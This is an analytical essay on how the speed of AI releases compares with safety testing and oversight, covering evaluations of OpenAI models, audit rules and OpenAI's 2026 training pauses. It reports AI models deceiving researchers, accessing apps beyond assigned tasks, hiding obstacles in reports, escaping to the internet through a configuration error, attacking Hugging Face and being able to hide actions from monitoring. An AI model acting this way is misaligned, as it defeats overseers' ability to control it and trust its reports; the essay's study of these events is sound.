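The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. Those six months probably fell within the seven between the end of GPT-4's training run and its release, when OpenAI was still adjusting the model's behaviour, so the testers did not have one finished model the whole time. One GPT-4 tester told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months, so a test lasting a few days could easily miss them.

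OpenAI replied in the same article that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story a week later, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Automation suits tests with a fixed list of questions, because software can run through thousands of them overnight, but it is less useful for finding faults that nobody has thought to test for, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI's automated tests missed that same month.

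Some later testers had weeks to examine a model. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its August 2025 release. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and asked OpenAI to fill in a checklist meant to show that the results weren't misleading. METR's published account is not fully independent because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it.

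SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually exact timetable:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI gives SecureBio access. |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers its first findings. |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions. |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report. |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model. |

In one test, SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra for help evading the safety screening of DNA orders. The test ran without OpenAI's biological filters, leaving only the model's trained refusals. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, but the first version of Astra refused only 2.1%. The updated version refused all of them. When active, the filters had blocked every request throughout, so the fault would have mattered mainly if someone got past them or had special access without them.

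Testing periods have become shorter, but so have the intervals between models. GPT-4's six months of testing equal about 18% of the time between GPT-3 and GPT-4, while GPT-6.2 Astra's 22 days equal about 29% of the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A smaller change may need less testing. But if some checks take the same time however much has changed, the percentages make the recent model's testing look more thorough than it was. The two testing periods also involved testers with different jobs, so the percentages don't establish a trend.

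### When changes come faster than responses

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the danger of frequent changes with a simple condition:

*τ*(capability) < *τ*(response).

If the typical interval between important changes to the AI systems in use is shorter than the time people need to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place, a second change can arrive before anyone has dealt with the first.

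Whether safety work can keep up with releases depends on which response you measure. OpenAI's main releases came 43 days apart on average in 2026. SecureBio took 18 days from first access to final report, and OpenAI finished rolling back the GPT-4o update within about five days of it reaching its first users. By these measures, testers and engineers could keep up.

Writing new tests takes longer than running them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network where a model must obtain the encrypted version of an administrator's password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, averaging 15 hours and about $168 each, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. Running all 12 one after another would take about a week. Building the test took twice as long as the interval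 between the two Astra models.

GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded every time, though more slowly. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to last at least a few months. Once every attempt succeeds, the test can still measure speed and cost, but it can't show whether the next model can do something harder. It also provides little evidence about the danger from the public product, because AISI tested a version without cyber safeguards on a network with no security staff watching for attacks.

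Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the condition alone does not show that control is falling behind, because existing safeguards may already cover a change and the developer can postpone a release until the response is ready. The size of the changes matters as well as their frequency.

They define the gap as the capabilities of AI systems minus the capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to control them. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a release every four weeks adds 2 points to capability, and that a review every eight weeks leads to improvements that add 4 points to control:

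| Week | Capability | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 8 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 12 | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| 16 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The response takes twice as long as the interval between releases, yet the gap returns to zero every eight weeks. If each review added only 3 points, the gap would widen by a point every eight weeks. The timing is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the gap keeps closing or keeps growing.

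No such scale exists for real systems. Even if it did, the gap could still be safe while widening, or already too large while staying constant. The condition is most useful as a reason to check which responses are late and what happens in the meantime.

### An eight-week evaluation and a four-week release interval

Suppose a developer releases a new version every four weeks, and a full evaluation takes eight. What happens depends on how many teams do the testing and when they start:

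| Arrangement | Versions tested | When the result arrives |
|---|---|---|
| One team, each version in turn | every version, but with a growing backlog | 8 weeks after release for version 1, and 4 weeks later for each further version |
| One team, always the newest version | every second version | 8 weeks after release |
| Two teams, starting at release | every version | 8 weeks after release |
| Two teams, starting 8 weeks before release | every version | on the day of release |

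Suppose a developer releases a new version every four weeks, and its only testing team takes eight weeks to test each one. If the team tests every version in turn, version *n* comes out in week 4(*n* − 1) and its result arrives in week 8*n*, a wait of 4*n* + 4 weeks. The result for version 6 arrives 28 weeks after its release, on the day the developer releases version 13. If the team skips to the newest version after each test, the wait stays at eight weeks, but half of the versions go untested.

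If each evaluation takes 8 weeks and a new version comes out every 4 weeks, Little's law gives 8 ÷ 4 = 2 evaluations that must run at once to cover every version. A second team removes the backlog. But if each team starts only when a version comes out, the result for version 1 arrives on the day version 3 replaces version 2.

Early access solves this problem with a single delay. The developer postpones its first release by eight weeks and then releases a version every four weeks as before. The response still takes longer than the interval between versions, but customers never receive an untested version.

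Early access works less well when an evaluation finds a fault. By the time the teams finish testing version 1, version 2 is halfway through testing and version 3 is ready to start. If the developer made each version by training the previous one further, all three may have the same fault. Repairing them and repeating every test would take at least eight more weeks.

After a developer repairs a fault in a model, testers can save time by repeating only the tests whose results the repair is likely to change, if they can predict its effects. SecureBio checked the updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra in a week. But narrow training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, so a quick check of the original fault can miss a new one elsewhere.

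### Rules tied to the calendar and rules tied to the model

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. At the average pace of 2026, OpenAI makes eight or nine main releases a year and Anthropic makes eleven. A yearly audit therefore provides little evidence about whether the current model is safe. It is better suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures, which change less often than its models. For example, auditors can check whether staff tested each model before release and acted on the results.

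Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI begins to transform the economy and society in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators continuously and deciding in advance which results should trigger a reassessment. One of their examples, based on what models can do rather than on the date, is an AI system completing several-week software projects on its own.

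The *International AI Safety Report* issued two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, between its full reports of January 2025 and February 2026, because the field was moving too quickly for one report a year. The updates followed developments in research and policy, not the release of any particular model. Governments can learn about a trend sooner from these updates, but the updates can't replace a test of the next model.

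Developers' own policies come closer to tracking changes in the model. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since replaced, required a new full assessment once effective computation had grown fourfold since the last fully assessed model, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every new frontier model, as well as smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. This matters because a model can do harm inside the company months before its release.

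Following the model also saves work when little has changed. METR had concluded from its GPT-5 evaluation that small further improvements were unlikely to make such models dangerous through automated AI research or by escaping and copying themselves. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found no important changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives or the ways it could act. The model succeeded half the time on tasks of about 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend. METR therefore treated it as a low-risk increment.

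A rule that requires a full assessment after a large enough change can fail if the developer measures the change from the wrong starting point. Suppose the threshold is a fourfold increase in computation and each version uses 1.2 times as much as the last. Comparing each version with the one before it would never trigger an assessment, but comparing it with the last fully assessed model would trigger one at the eighth new version, because 1.2⁸ is about 4.3.

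A trigger for full evaluation can also measure the wrong thing. GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities were similar to GPT-6 Astra's. It scored around 61% on a virology test, up about three points, and 69.8% on evading DNA screening when tested without safeguards, down from 72.8%. Under a rule based only on these scores, the model could have skipped a full evaluation even though its trained refusals had almost disappeared.

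Changes outside the model matter too. Users may discover a new way around its safeguards, or a company may connect it to a more powerful tool. Regularly scheduled assessments can prompt developers to look for such changes even when the weights are the same. The most defensible rule is therefore to require a full assessment after a large enough change in either capabilities or safeguards since the last one, or after a fixed time if no such change occurs. Anthropic's 2024 policy had roughly this form, though its trigger for changes covered only capabilities.

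### How speed can improve safety

Developers can deliver safety fixes sooner when release cycles are short. If a company releases a model once a year, customers may have to wait months for better safety training, whereas a company that updates its model every few weeks can include it in the next version.

Small steps also make faults easier to trace. If one of eight changes in a release causes a problem, engineers can find it in three rounds of testing by removing half of the remaining suspects each time, whereas a release with a single change needs no such search. Halving works less well when changes interact, as OpenAI suspected they had in GPT-4o. Customers also lose less from a return to the previous version when it is only slightly worse.

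Automation could shorten repairs further. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which automated researchers mitigated ten target failures. Because somebody had already identified these failures, the result is evidence that automation can speed up repair, but not that it can speed up discovery. Mitigation also doesn't always remove the problem. Some earlier repairs of misaligned models only hid it from the standard tests.

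AI can help find safety problems when success is easy to recognise. After a security incident in September 2026, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated systems. An agent that reaches the internet has plainly found a hole in the defences, but there is no equally clear signal that a model has begun to flatter its users.

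Slowing down can also add risk. Gan divides the danger of losing control of AI into step hazard, which comes from advancing to a more capable model, and state hazard, which builds up for as long as a model is in use. Spreading the same steps over more months increases the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, unless the extra time makes the models safer.

Suppose a developer takes four steps, each with a hazard of 0.02, and every month of use adds 0.005. If the steps take 12 months, the total hazard is 4 × 0.02 + 12 × 0.005 = 0.14. If they take 24 months, it is 0.20. The probability of a catastrophe is

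1 − *e*^(−total hazard),

or about 13% at the faster pace and 18% at the slower one. In this invented case, safety research during the extra year would have to reduce the total hazard by 30% just to make up for the delay.

The main unknown is how much protection safety research can provide. In Gan's scenario, research must halve the danger about 5.8 times to keep the monthly risk below a set ceiling. That would take 17.2 months with all of a company's computing power, and the company has at most 30 months before a rival might overtake it. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Although his figures rest on forecasters' judgments rather than measurements, they show that a pause helps only if people use it to reduce the danger.

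In his model, smaller steps don't reduce the total step hazard, which depends only on how far capabilities advance. They could reduce it in practice if the developer got the test results from each step before starting the next, and used what it learned to change that next step.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI slowed parts of its own development three times in the summer and autumn of 2026. For two weeks in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity. It also planned to limit the most advanced cyber features to a group of testers at first, so that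 most customers could use the model before they had access to its most dangerous abilities.

The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had its agents test the defences. It then fixed the flaws they found, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

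OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol about eight days later, all while the training of its most capable models was on hold. Customers could hardly have noticed the pause from the release dates. A company with finished models in reserve can stop training for 11 days without delaying a launch, which may make it more willing to take a short pause.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.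 The response took 11 days if OpenAI's own judgment is enough, but it was still unfinished in late October if outsiders must confirm all the repairs.

In the third decision, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, but that in internal tests it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said publicly that the model fell short in keeping to what users had authorised and in telling them what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

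OpenAI kept releasing smaller models in the meantime. It published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document for updates to those two models, on 7 October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. GPT-6.1 Astra could have come out on any day in October, so the cancellation delayed the next Astra by 17 to 47 days.

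The extra weeks did not solve every problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a separate section called "Blocker Deception". Poor reporting to users was one of the two reasons OpenAI had given for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Because OpenAI's comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, the new models may still have been much better than the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

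OpenAI also found that the new models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and it adjusted their refusals. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. This is harder to address with longer testing, because a model that behaves better because it recognises a test will give the same misleading result on more tests of the same kind. Testers would need more realistic tests, which take time to build.

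Some outside test results for GPT-6.2 Astra became public only after its release. AISI's cyber results appeared about two weeks later, and SecureBio published its findings on 2 December, 15 days after the release. That delay is about a third of the average time between OpenAI's main releases in 2026.
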